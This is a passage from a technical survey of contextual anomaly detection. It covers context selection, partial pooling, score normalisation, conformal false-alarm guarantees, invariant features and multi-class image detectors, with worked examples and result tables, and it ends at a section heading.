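An anomaly that lasts can also shift the baseline. *Diffusion-Induced Spatial Attention Overlapping Community Detection* (2026) reports that a network detector missed anomalies because the baseline it compared traffic with had come to include the anomaly. Many detectors that keep learning store old examples and relearn them at each update to avoid forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that one corrupted example can therefore affect every later update.

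*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) measured how false samples affect small personal baselines. Some biometric login systems store a few samples of a user's features and automatically add new ones to keep up with changes in the person. For some classifiers, inserting a single false sample gave an attacker a success rate of over 40%. The paper also proposes a defence that looks for consecutive updates pointing in a similar direction. For a single sample, it can miss about 7% of false updates while rejecting about 7% of legitimate ones. After two false samples, it detected more than 99% of attacks, as expected if its errors were independent, since it would then miss both samples only 0.5% of the time.

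The effect of contaminated training data also depends on the type of detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack data to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors for a water treatment plant, up to 10% of the original amount. Performance fell most for detectors that score an input by its distance from nearby training points or by the local density. One likely reason is that a few stored attacks are enough to make similar attacks look normal. An isolation forest and principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the data vary, were fairly stable. Good results on clean data didn't predict which detectors would remain stable.

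For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues drew the added attacks from the same recordings as the test attacks, so some may have been near copies. This would exaggerate the damage to distance-based detectors. On the other hand, the researchers set the alarm thresholds with clean, labelled data, which a company might not have if an intruder had tampered with its logs.

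## Which context should a detector use, and how much data does each context need?

A company's login records can be split by contexts such as user, machine, department or hour. A finer split describes normal behaviour more precisely but leaves fewer examples of it in each group.

### Choosing the context from the data

In most systems an expert decides which attributes are context, but King and colleagues let the data decide. Their detector is a conditional Wasserstein autoencoder, a network whose training pushes its codes towards a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve. It receives one column of a table as the context and reconstructs the other columns. They pick the column as follows:

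1. Treat each column in turn as the context, and include the option of no context.
2. For each option, train a new network for one epoch, a single pass through the normal training data.
3. On separate normal data, calculate the average of −log p(x|c) − log p(c). The reconstruction error stands in for the first term, and the second comes from how often each context value occurs in the training data.
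4. Keep the option with the lowest total.

A novelty score for contextual anomalies should leave out −log p(c), but including the term makes candidate contexts comparable. Without it, a column that is hard to reconstruct would look like a good context only because the network no longer had to reconstruct it. A user name with 1,000 equally common values adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the total, while a yes-or-no column adds at most log 2, or about 0.69.

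King and colleagues tested the method on eight tables. The last column below shows the results for whichever context gave the highest AUC on the test data.

| Dataset | No context | Chosen context | Best context in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.654 | 0.687 (loan) | 0.695 (education) |
| BETH, computer security | 0.996 | 0.996 (none) | 0.997 (number of arguments) |
| Census | 0.676 | 0.743 (occupation) | 0.743 (occupation) |
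| Contraception survey | 0.702 | 0.751 (husband's education) | 0.787 (contraceptive method) |
| KDD, network intrusions | 0.674 | 0.639 (guest login) | 0.872 (network service) |
| LANL, computer logins | 0.999 | 0.999 (login ID) | 1.000 (authentication package) |
| Solar flares | 0.678 | 0.895 (C-class flares) | 0.906 (X-class flares) |
| Spotify songs | 0.697 | 0.665 (loudness) | 0.711 (valence) |
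| Mean | 0.760 | 0.797 | 0.839 |

The chosen context helped on four datasets, made no difference on two and hurt on Spotify. King and colleagues report conflicting results for KDD. In their main comparison, the procedure chose the guest-login column and the AUC was 0.639. In their comparison with the best context, it chose no context, so its AUC was the unconditioned network's 0.674, and its mean AUC over all datasets was 0.801. The 0.639 fits their statement that the procedure matched or beat the unconditioned network on all but two datasets, since the two exceptions would then be KDD and Spotify.

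Almost three-quarters of the average gain comes from the solar flare dataset, which has 1,066 rows, including 43 anomalies. The average gain over the other seven datasets is only 0.012. King and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The 0.839 is an upper limit, since choosing those contexts requires labelled anomalies. Picking the highest of many noisy results, such as those for the 38 columns in the census data, also inflates it. Both problems also apply to their comparison of four kinds of conditional detector, where the best context raised the AUC by between 4% and 12% on average. On KDD, the kind of model mattered more than the context. Conditioning on the network service raised the AUC from 0.674 to 0.872, but five detectors of other kinds did better without any context, and the best reached 0.939.

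The selection rule also has a basic limitation. The product p(x|c) · p(c) is the joint distribution of the whole table whichever column is used as c, so a perfect model would give every option the same total. The differences in step 3 show which choice of context the network learns fastest, and that may not be the one that reveals the anomalies. The rule found the best context on only one of the eight datasets.

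### When one context is not enough

In *Wisdom of the contexts*, Calikus and Nowaczyk argue that no single context reveals every anomaly. In a heating system, high heat consumption is normal in winter and abnormal in summer, so the context for judging it is the outdoor temperature. A broken valve sends too much hot water through the pipes, but a large flow is normal when the building is using a lot of heat, so a detector needs heat consumption as the context to find this fault. However, a detector that always used consumption as context would never flag a building for using too much heat in July.

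Their system builds one detector for each of many contexts and asks an expert to label a few records. It favours anomalies that most detectors miss, because a context that reveals one of these is probably useful. It then gives the useful contexts more weight and drops the irrelevant ones. On 18 datasets it significantly outperformed detectors without labels and other ways of choosing which records to label. However, the method needs an expert and some real anomalies, which a new installation may not have.

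Adding more attributes to a single context is no substitute, and it quickly reduces the data available for each combination of values. With 50 users, 24 hours and 7 weekdays, there are 8,400 combinations. A million login records would give an average of about 119 per combination, but many combinations, such as an accountant at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, would have none. King and colleagues use one column at a time partly for this reason.

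### How many examples make a personal baseline worthwhile?

Suppose people's true resting pulses vary around the population average m with variance τ², and each person's readings vary around their own true average with variance σ². These are the between-context and within-context terms of the law of total variance. Someone who predicts a person's next reading from the population average makes an expected squared error of σ² + τ². If they use the average of n earlier readings from that person instead, the error is σ² + σ²/n. The personal average is therefore better when

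n > σ²/τ².

The right-hand side is the square of the index of individuality. Blood sugar has an index of 0.48, which gives 0.23, so even one earlier result from a patient predicts the next better than the population average does. If σ is 10 and τ is only 2, as might happen with nearly identical machines, a machine's own average needs more than 25 readings to predict better than the average across machines.

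The formula counts independent readings, so sixty pulse readings from one quiet hour are worth far fewer than sixty from different days.

A detector doesn't have to choose between the two averages. It can combine them, which statisticians call partial pooling:

estimate = w · (personal average) + (1 − w) · m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

If the population average is 70, σ is 10 and τ is 5, a person with four readings has w = 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5. If those readings average 58, the estimate is 64. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in estimating a person's true average.

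| Readings | Weight on personal average | Error, population average | Error, personal average | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Partial pooling helps most around the point where the two averages are equally good. With many readings it makes little difference.

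Partial pooling also changes which readings trigger an alarm. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the normal range for the person with four readings is about 48 to 92 using the population average alone and 43 to 85 using partial pooling, so only partial pooling flags a reading of 88. But the formula assumes that everyone comes from the same bell curve. For an athlete whose readings average 48, the estimate is 66 after one reading and still 52 after 16.

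The spread is harder to estimate than the average. Suppose a detector estimates both from five readings of one person and flags anything more than two standard deviations from the average. If the readings follow a bell curve, it wrongly flags about 14% of normal readings instead of the intended 5%. With 20 readings, the rate is about 7%. With few readings per person, a detector can estimate each person's average from their own data and take the typical within-person spread from population data, as laboratories do for personal ranges.

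### Borrowing from similar contexts

Partial pooling works for separate groups such as patients or machines. When the context consists of measurements such as age, height and income, almost no two cases share exactly the same values, so a detector has to learn from cases with similar values.

Liang and Parthasarathy (2016), in *Robust Contextual Outlier Detection*, use credit-card purchases as an example, with the cardholder's income as context. Some customers have incomes unlike anyone else's. The 2007 method of Song and colleagues gave its highest outlier score to one of these customers, even though that customer's spending fitted the general trend that people with higher incomes spend more. It gave far lower scores to three others who broke the trend.

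Their own method, ROCOD, predicts the normal amount in two ways. The local prediction is the average amount spent by customers with similar incomes. The global prediction comes from a regression on all customers. ROCOD combines the two as

expected value = λ · local + (1 − λ) · global, where λ = √(nᵢ / n_max).

Here nᵢ is the number of customers similar to customer i, and n_max is the largest such number in the data. If n_max is 400, a customer with 100 similar customers gets λ = 0.5, one with four gets 0.1, and one with none gets 0, so its expected value comes entirely from the regression. The novelty score is the distance between the actual and expected values.

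The weight on the local average can fall even when that average is as reliable as before, a drawback that partial pooling avoids. If the company recruits many customers with average incomes and n_max rises to 10,000, λ for the customer with 100 similar customers falls from 0.5 to 0.1. ROCOD also doesn't account for how widely the spending of similar customers varies, much as the classic z-score uses a single spread for everyone.

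The average can also be a poor guide to what is normal because, as Li and van Leeuwen point out, it need not be the most likely value. For example, if the context doesn't record exercise, the average pulse of 110 hardly ever occurs. They use a quantile regression forest, a collection of decision trees that estimates percentiles of x for each context. Neighbouring percentiles lie close together where values are common and far apart where they are rare. Each attribute's novelty score rises with the width of the gap its value falls into, so 110 gets a high score. The detector adds up these scores, so each one shows how much its attribute contributed to the alarm.

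### A score that admits its uncertainty

None of these scores shows how reliable it is. The normalcy score of Bindini and colleagues does. It has the form

score = (x − f(c)) / g(c),

where f(c) is the expected value in context c and g(c) is the normal spread there. They estimate f and the logarithm of g with Gaussian processes, a kind of regression that also gives the uncertainty of its own estimates. The uncertainty is larger in contexts with few training examples. The score therefore has a range of plausible values, and the method reports the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability.

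Suppose an aorta measures 37 mm in a patient for whom 32 mm is expected and the spread is 3 mm. The score is the difference divided by the spread, or 1.7, which is below the usual threshold of 2. If the detector has seen few similar patients and the spread could be from 2 to 4 mm, the score could be from 1.25 to 2.5, so a doctor might want another test.

Bindini and colleagues compared methods on five public datasets with artificial anomalies. The plain Z-score in the table uses a linear regression and the same spread for every context. The local outlier factor and the isolation forest don't distinguish context from behaviour.

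| Method | Abalone | Concrete | Electric motor | Fish toxicity | Yacht | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy score | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Plain Z-score | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| ROCOD | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Isolation forest | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
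| Local outlier factor | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The plain Z-score beat ROCOD on all five datasets and the quantile forest on three. Bindini and colleagues note that earlier comparisons left out this simple method. Anyone building a detector should try it before anything more complicated. The non-contextual detectors did worse on average, though the local outlier factor beat the quantile forest on the abalone data.

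A detector can also use the interval to decide when to abstain. When Bindini and colleagues left out the 5% of test cases with the widest intervals, the AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on the concrete data and from 0.92 to 0.95 on fish toxicity. When they instead left out the 5% with the most unusual contexts, the AUC fell to 0.86 on concrete and stayed at 0.92 on fish toxicity.

An interval can be wide because the context is unusual or because x is very abnormal. Uncertainty about the spread has more effect when x is far from its expected value. A system that raised no alert when it abstained could therefore miss the most serious cases, so it should pass every case it abstains on to a person.

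The test on patients with a malformed heart valve is weaker evidence about context than it appears. After training on normal subjects, the detector identified patients with an enlarged aorta significantly better than ROCOD and the quantile forest did. But Bindini and colleagues counted an aorta as enlarged if it reached the 40 mm limit in medical guidelines, which is the same for everyone. Sorting the patients by diameter alone would therefore give a perfect AUC. Under this definition, a small woman with a 38 mm aorta counts as normal, even though that is far too wide for her.

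The normalcy score handles one measurement at a time, so it would miss an aorta with an abnormal overall shape if each diameter was normal. *Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on all the measurements together. Training mixes a normal record b with random noise z to get (1 − t)z + tb, where t is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, t and the context, and learns to predict b − z. A record that doesn't fit its context should give a large prediction error. The novelty score is the average error over 256 random mixtures, with each measurement's contribution capped so that one extreme value can't dominate the score. Across 20 datasets, the detector had a better average rank than 13 others.

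*Flow-CAD* scales the error for each measurement by that measurement's spread across the whole table. Because the scale is the same in every context, normal records can get higher scores in contexts where normal values vary more. A conditional model can therefore still need a correction before one threshold suits every context.

### Putting scores from different contexts on one scale

King and colleagues divide each score by the highest score among the normal training data from the same context. They don't do this for their unconditioned network, so part of its worse performance may come from using one threshold for all contexts.

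The highest score is an awkward reference for correcting scores because it grows with the amount of data, typically from about 3 standard deviations for 100 examples to 5.3 for a million. A new value three standard deviations from the mean would get a corrected score of about 1 in the smaller context and 0.57 in the larger one. The smaller context would therefore raise more false alarms, even if both had the same spread.

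The sound-detection competition described earlier, DCASE, now tests this problem. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 2025 edition, which provides 990 normal training clips of each machine in its usual conditions and only 10 in new conditions, such as a different speed, load or background noise. The detector gets no label showing which conditions a test clip comes from, and it must use one threshold for both.

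Over seven machine types, the organisers' simplest autoencoder had an average AUC of 0.67 for the usual conditions and 0.53 for the new ones. For the fan, it had 0.71 and 0.39. Both AUCs use the same anomalous clips, from both conditions, and differ only in the normal clips, so the gap means that normal clips from the new conditions got higher anomaly scores than those from the usual ones. The 2026 edition, described in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026), kept the 990 and 10 clips and added a second microphone farther from the machine. The simple autoencoder, which uses only one microphone, again averaged 0.67 and 0.53.

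Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, correct the scores without knowing the conditions. Their detectors turn each clip into a list of numbers and measure its distance d to the normal reference clips. The corrected score of a test clip x is

score(x) = min over y of d(x, y) / d(y, y′),

where y is a reference clip and y′ is the reference clip closest to y. Dividing by d(y, y′) allows for larger distances where the reference clips are far apart.

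Suppose reference clips from the usual conditions lie 0.02 apart and the few from the new conditions lie 0.10 apart. A normal clip from the new conditions is 0.08 from its nearest reference clip, and a faulty clip from the usual conditions is 0.06 from its nearest. Without the correction, the normal clip looks more novel. The correction divides each distance by the spacing of the reference clips for that condition, so the normal clip scores 0.8 and the faulty one scores 3. The detector can calculate the divisors in advance, so the correction adds almost no computation at run time.

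The table averages results over five detectors on the competition data from 2022 to 2025. Each number combines AUCs with partial AUCs, which cover only low false-alarm rates. The last two rows show the correction above and a version of it that subtracts d(y, y′) instead of dividing by it.

| Correction | Usual conditions | New conditions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 0.528 | 0.582 |
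| Local outlier factor | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Standardising scores by condition | 0.619 | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| Dividing by local distance | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.615 |
| Subtracting local distance | 0.624 | 0.605 | 0.620 |

Every correction improves results in the new conditions and worsens them in the usual ones. Standardising by condition does almost as well as the two local methods, but it needs condition labels and the scores of all the test clips, so it can't be used on single clips as they arrive. The best combined result, 0.620, is still low.

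If a faulty recording gets into the reference data, dividing by local distance can give low scores to later faults that resemble it. The faulty recording probably lies far from the other clips, so its divisor is large.

The divisor can also use several neighbours of y, but a clip from the new conditions has only nine others from the same conditions. A tenth neighbour has to come from the usual conditions, and its distance does not show how tightly the ten clips cluster. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues therefore recommend one neighbour unless there is a good reason to use more. Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, look for a sudden jump in the distances and stop adding neighbours there. Across several detectors and datasets, this made the results less sensitive to the number of neighbours.

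### Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate

A corrected score still needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets one with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, whatever the detector and whatever the distribution of the data. It uses n normal examples that played no part in training. For a new input with score s, it calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1),

and raises an alarm if p is at most α, the desired false-alarm rate. If the new input is normal and comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α.

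*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that the smallest possible p-value with n normal examples is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 normal examples, or 99 in every context if each is calibrated separately. A rate of 0.1% requires 999. With the 10 clips from new conditions in the sound competition, the detector can raise an alarm only if the allowed false-alarm rate is at least 1/11, or about 9%.

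With exactly 99 examples, the detector raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds all of theirs. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with a particular set can be higher. About one context in seven would have a true rate above 2%, and one in 20 a rate above 3%. Being 95% sure that a given context's rate is at most 1% takes 299 normal examples, again with the highest score as the threshold. The same paper develops a calibration method with this stricter kind of guarantee, which catches fewer novelties on average.

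If one of the 99 examples is an undetected fault and has the highest score, the detector misses every new fault that scores lower. With 199 examples, a score can trigger an alarm at the 1% level even if one calibration score is higher, so one bad example does less harm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that contamination usually makes the method raise too few alarms, but it can cause too many false alarms if the hidden anomalies have lower scores than the normal examples.

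Pooling the calibration data from all contexts makes it easier to reach 99 examples, but the guarantee then holds only on average across contexts, so the detector can still fail in one of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

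A guarantee for each individual context would solve this, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data when contexts vary continuously, as age and height do. Barber and colleagues recall earlier researchers' proof that, without such assumptions, any method with this guarantee must produce infinitely wide ranges of normal values on average. This is because no earlier patient has exactly the same age and height as the new one, and normal values could change abruptly at that exact point.

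*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version of the result that is easier to apply to alarms. If a method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every exact context, its chance of flagging any given value, however extreme, is also at most 1%, so it detects novelties no better than an alarm that goes off at random 1% of the time.

Barber and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, in which the guarantee must hold for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple way to keep false alarms at 1% in all such groups is to hold the overall rate to 0.1%, since even if all the false alarms fell in one group, its rate would be at most 0.1%/10% = 1%. They prove that, for continuous contexts, no method can do essentially better. Holding the overall rate to 0.1% still needs 999 calibration examples and misses many moderate novelties.

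Guarantees become practical when the builder fixes the groups in advance. With a finite list, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, the builder can calibrate separately for each group that has enough normal examples. Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all the patients within some distance of a given one. Their method calculates a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new patient and uses the highest. It sets each threshold for a slightly lower false alarm rate than usual, to allow for the search over groups. If the groups have a simple shape and there is plenty of data, the resulting ranges are nearly as narrow as if the builder knew the true distribution of the errors in every group.

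## Can one detector manage without being told the context?

Conditional detectors and per-context models both need the context of each new input, which often isn't recorded. For example, a microphone in a factory hall picks up whichever machine is running, and one camera may inspect every product on a mixed assembly line.

A single detector can rely on features that are the same in every context, work out the context from the input, or compare the input with a few normal examples from the same context. A score that depends on the input alone still fails when a novelty looks exactly like normal data from another context. The detector can do better only if the input contains some information about its context or the detector receives something besides the input.

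### Features that stay the same in every environment

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every input has a part that determines whether it is an anomaly and a part that is only style, and that the environment affects only the style. For a tissue slide, the environment could be the hospital that made it, and the style could be the colour of the stain. If this assumption is true, a detector should use features whose distribution is the same in every environment.

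The features must also keep enough information to tell normal inputs from anomalies. In their example, an input has three numbers. It is normal if x₁ = x₂, with both between 0 and 1, and x₃ stands for the environment. A detector that keeps only x₁ ignores the environment but cannot tell the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). A detector that keeps all three, and has trained only on data with x₃ = 0, may flag every input from a new environment. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ solves both problems.

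To push a network towards such features, Carvalho and colleagues add a penalty to its training:

penalty = Σ MMD(p(z | normal, e), p(z | normal, e′)),

where z stands for the features and the sum runs over all pairs of different environments e and e′. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ, and the drift test of Cobb and Van Looveren uses the same idea. The penalty compares only normal data because the training set contains nothing else. The builder has to know the environment of each training image, but not that of a new one.

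Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six image detectors and tested them on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The hospitals differ in staining, imaging and patients. The researchers trained the detectors on normal tissue from two or three hospitals and then used them to detect tumours in images from the others. The penalty raised the AUC at the new hospitals by 0.02 to 0.08.

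A second test used photographs of birds, with water birds as normal and land birds as novel. The training data had 3,498 photographs with land in the background and only 184 with water. All six detectors did worse on test photographs with water backgrounds than on those with land backgrounds. The penalty raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 and nearly eliminated the difference.

Both tests suit the method because the correct label doesn't depend on which hospital a tumour is found in or where a gull is standing. If the purpose were to find birds outside their usual habitat, the same penalty would remove information about the background, which the detector would need along with the type of bird.

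In the earlier two-context example, normal values follow N(0, 1) in context A and N(6, 1) in context B. The feature |x − 3| has the same distribution in both, so the penalty is zero. A detector using this feature would flag the value 3, which is normal in neither context, so invariance does fix the blurring. It does nothing about the masking, because the feature equals 3 for both 0 and 6, and a value of 6 in A therefore looks typical.

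Some variables are better treated as context than removed as nuisances. Carvalho and colleagues describe a bank whose transactions mostly take place in business hours. They would remove the influence of time, because a detector that relies on it may miss fraud at noon and flag honest customers who are active at night. A conditional detector avoids these errors without discarding the time, because it compares each night transaction with others made at night.

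As Carvalho and colleagues strengthened the penalty, performance rose and then fell. At the extreme, a network can give every input the same features, which are perfectly invariant but useless for detecting novelties. Choosing the best strength by AUC requires examples of novelties.

Newer methods try to work without environment labels. *Renormaly* (2026) alters images without changing their content and estimates the nuisance directions from how the features change. *SPARC* (2026) takes a few normal images from the new site and, for each position in the picture, removes every direction in which their features differ. It cannot separate changes in lighting from ordinary differences between products, so it removes both. If defect-free metal parts vary in surface grain, for example, a scratch that appears only as a change of grain may also be removed.

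### Finding the right machine by its sound

The DCASE competitions in sound detection normally tell a detector which machine each recording comes from. In *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan withheld this information during testing but kept the labels in the training data. They used data from five competitions, held in 2020 and from 2022 to 2025, and merged the recordings of all the machines in each test set, which covered between 7 and 21 machines.

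Suppose a detector has a separate novelty score sₘ(x) for each machine m. Without knowing the machine, it can take the lowest:

s(x) = minₘ sₘ(x).

This amounts to guessing that the recording comes from the machine whose normal sounds it fits best. If the guess is always right, the detector does exactly as well as one that knows the machine. After scoring all the recordings, the researchers used the true labels to calculate results for each machine separately. They averaged the AUC with the partial AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, and measured the loss as a share of performance above chance:

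loss = 1 − (A_unknown − 0.5) / (A_known − 0.5).

The table shows some of the detectors. In the last column, 0% means guessing at random and 100% means always choosing the right machine. BEATs is a pretrained sound network that the researchers used without further training. The correction is for local density, as in the previous section.

| Detector | Machine known | Machine unknown | Loss | Machine identified |
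|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to tell machines apart | 0.660 | 0.658 | 1.6% | 92.6% |
| The same, with correction | 0.703 | 0.697 | 3.2% | 88.9% |
| BEATs | 0.645 | 0.638 | 4.6% | 90.5% |
| BEATs, with correction | 0.673 | 0.654 | 11.1% | 80.6% |
| Separate autoencoders | 0.567 | 0.554 | 19.5% | 86.4% |

Detectors trained to tell machines apart lost the least. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan explain that this training makes them less sensitive to background noise, which carries no information about the machine. The autoencoders' score fell by only 0.013, but this was a 19.5% loss because they were barely better than chance to begin with. The score of a detector built on another pretrained network, EAT, fell by more (0.022).

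The correction made the detectors better at finding faults, although they became worse at identifying machines. With it, the detector trained to tell machines apart scored 0.697 without being given the machine's identity, compared with 0.660 for the uncorrected version that was given it. Mistaking one machine for another does little harm if both give nearly the same score, as two fans of the same model might.

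The minimum score across machines is never higher than the true machine's own score, so at a fixed threshold a missing label can cause more misses but not more false alarms. The risk of a miss grows with the number of machines. If each other machine has an independent 1% chance of matching a given fault well enough to hide it, 6% of faults are hidden among 7 machines, 18% among 21 and 63% among 100.

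The test is also limited to recordings that each contain one machine from a fixed, known set. In a hall where several machines run at once, a detector would have to identify and score each one.

### One model for fifteen products

Product photographs suit a detector that isn't told the context, because the product is usually visible in the image. Developers used to train a separate model for each product. You et al. (2022) trained one model, UniAD, on all 15 categories of MVTec-AD and reached an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.881 for the best competing method trained in the same way. To stop the network from copying its input, UniAD hides each patch and its neighbours when rebuilding that patch, so the network has to use the rest of the image.

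Guo and colleagues closed the remaining gap to separate models with Dinomaly2 in 2025. The largest version had an average AUC of 0.999 on MVTec-AD and 0.993 on the 12 products of VisA. A smaller version, Dinomaly2-B, scored 0.998 on MVTec-AD and 0.992 on VisA, whether they pooled the products or trained it separately on each one.

Dinomaly2 uses a large pretrained image network that stays frozen. The network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, and also produces a class token, a list of the same length that summarises the whole image. A second network learns to rebuild the patch lists, using only normal images for training. The novelty score is the average error over the 1% of the image with the largest errors.

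Before this reconstruction, Dinomaly2 subtracts the class token from every patch:

recentred patch = patch − class token.

Suppose each list has two numbers, and the class token is (4, 0) for a highway and (0, 4) for a pedestrian walkway. A patch showing a car is (5, 5) in both places. Subtracting the class token gives (1, 5) on the highway and (5, 1) on the walkway. The network has trained on cars only at (1, 5), so it should rebuild the car on the walkway badly, even though the detector has no label for the scene.

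Because the summary comes from the same image as the possible anomaly, the anomaly could distort it. A car that fills most of the picture could pull the class token towards that of a highway image, which would make the car look more normal. Rushe and Mac Namee avoided this by averaging their embeddings over a context's training data.

With all the other parts of Dinomaly2 in place, the recentring added little, raising the AUC from 0.996 to 0.997 on MVTec-AD and from 0.982 to 0.989 on VisA.

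Recognising the product doesn't put all the scores on one scale, so Dinomaly2-B still lost a little in the earlier test that ranked the images of all products in one list. It lost more at marking the defective pixels, where the area under the precision-recall curve on MVTec-AD fell from 0.693 to 0.624.

*Dual Prototype-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Scalable Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that a single model still loses noticeable accuracy as the number of categories grows.

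Masking can occur even when a photograph makes the product obvious. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exploring Intrinsic Normal Prototypes within a Single Image for Universal Anomaly Detection* that the normal background in photographs of hazelnuts resembles some defects in cables. PatchCore, which compares each patch with stored normal patches, could therefore accept a damaged cable if its store covers all products. Its AUC on MVTec-AD was 0.991 with a separate store for each product and 0.890 in the mixed test, although part of that drop comes from the shared threshold.

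Luo and colleagues take the normal reference from the test image instead. Their detector summarizes the image as about six typical patches, rebuilds the image from them, and flags the parts it rebuilds badly. With one model for all products, it reached an AUC of 0.997 on MVTec-AD and 0.989 on VisA. The method relies on most defects being small, because an image that is defective all over contains no normal patches to learn from.

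### A few normal examples in place of a label

You can't tell from a pulse of 150 alone whether the person is asleep, but the readings around it may show it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use this kind of context in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, judging each input against the batch it arrives in. In their example, a cat is normal in a batch of cats but an anomaly in a batch of dogs.

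The simplest version subtracts the batch's average from each input and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of nine pulses of 70 and one of 150, the average is 78 and the standard deviation is 24, so the 150 is 3 standard deviations from the average and each 70 is only a third of one. In a batch of nine pulses of 150 and one of 70, the 70 is 3 standard deviations from the average and each 150 is a third of one.

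Many neural networks already contain such a step, called batch normalisation, between their layers. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained these networks on many small detection tasks. In each task, most of the batch came from one group of data and the rest from other groups, which served as pretend anomalies. The networks learned to treat the majority of any batch as normal, including batches from groups they had never trained on.

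One of their tests measures masking directly. They trained on medical images of nine kinds of organ and tested on the other two, repeating this for every pair of neighbouring classes, so the same image is normal in one test and novel in another. A detector without adaptation had an AUC of 0.50, as expected from a score that depends on the image alone. The batch method reached 0.81 when 1% of the test images were novel and 0.78 when 10% were.

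They also trained detectors on Kyoto network traffic from 2006 to 2010. On traffic from 2014 and 2015, with 1% attacks in the test data, batch training raised the AUC of Deep SVDD from 0.35 to 0.62 and that of another detector, NTL, from 0.41 to 0.63. With 20% attacks, the two adapted detectors still scored 0.59 and 0.62. Every unadapted detector in the comparison scored at or below chance.

An AUC of 0.62 is still poor, and the method depends on most of each batch being normal. In the full Kyoto collection, most connections are attacks, so a detector given a batch straight from the stream would treat attacks as normal. Each batch must also come from one context. If it mixes resting and running pulses, the blurring problem returns and a pulse of 110 looks typical.

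In product inspection, the examples can be a few photographs of sound products. *UnifiedAD*, by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), needs one normal image per product and no further training. It works as follows:

1. A frozen image network turns the reference image into features for each patch.
2. The detector keeps the features that responded to defects in a separate collection and that stay stable when the reference image is slightly altered.
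3. It finds the main directions in which these features vary across the reference image.
4. For each patch of a new image, it measures the part that these directions cannot explain.
5. It turns this remainder into a p-value by counting how many patches of the altered reference have a remainder at least as large.

Step 5 uses the same formula as conformal calibration but doesn't give the same guarantee, because the patches of one photograph are not independent examples of the product.

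The table compares AUCs for different numbers of normal images per product. WinCLIP is a detector based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

| Detector | Normal images per product | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | 1 | 0.931 | 0.838 |
| UnifiedAD | 1 | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| PatchCore | 4 | 0.749 | 0.626 |
| Dinomaly2-B | 4 | 0.981 | 0.967 |
| Dinomaly2-B | 16 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
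| UniAD | All (about 240 in MVTec-AD) | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| Dinomaly2-B | All | 0.998 | 0.992 |

UnifiedAD does better with one image per product than UniAD did with all the images. Much of this performance comes from data about other things, because the frozen network was trained on a vast number of ordinary images and UnifiedAD chooses its features using images of defective products from the other collection. A factory whose products look unlike anything in those data might need more examples.

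UnifiedAD's reference image has to show the right product, so someone must still know which product is on the line. Using an image instead of a label has the advantage that a new product needs only a photograph.

A detector may also ignore the example it receives. *Learning to Detect Multi-class Anomalies with Just One Normal Image Prompt* (Gao, 2025) extends UniAD to compare each image with one normal photograph. If trained only on normal images, the network could learn to rebuild each image from itself and make little use of the photograph. Gao therefore added artificial defects to some training images and trained the network to restore the originals with the photograph's help. *Anlu*, the detector that learns from a recording of normal operation, solves the same problem with pairs in which only the recording differs.

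### Novelties that are normal somewhere else

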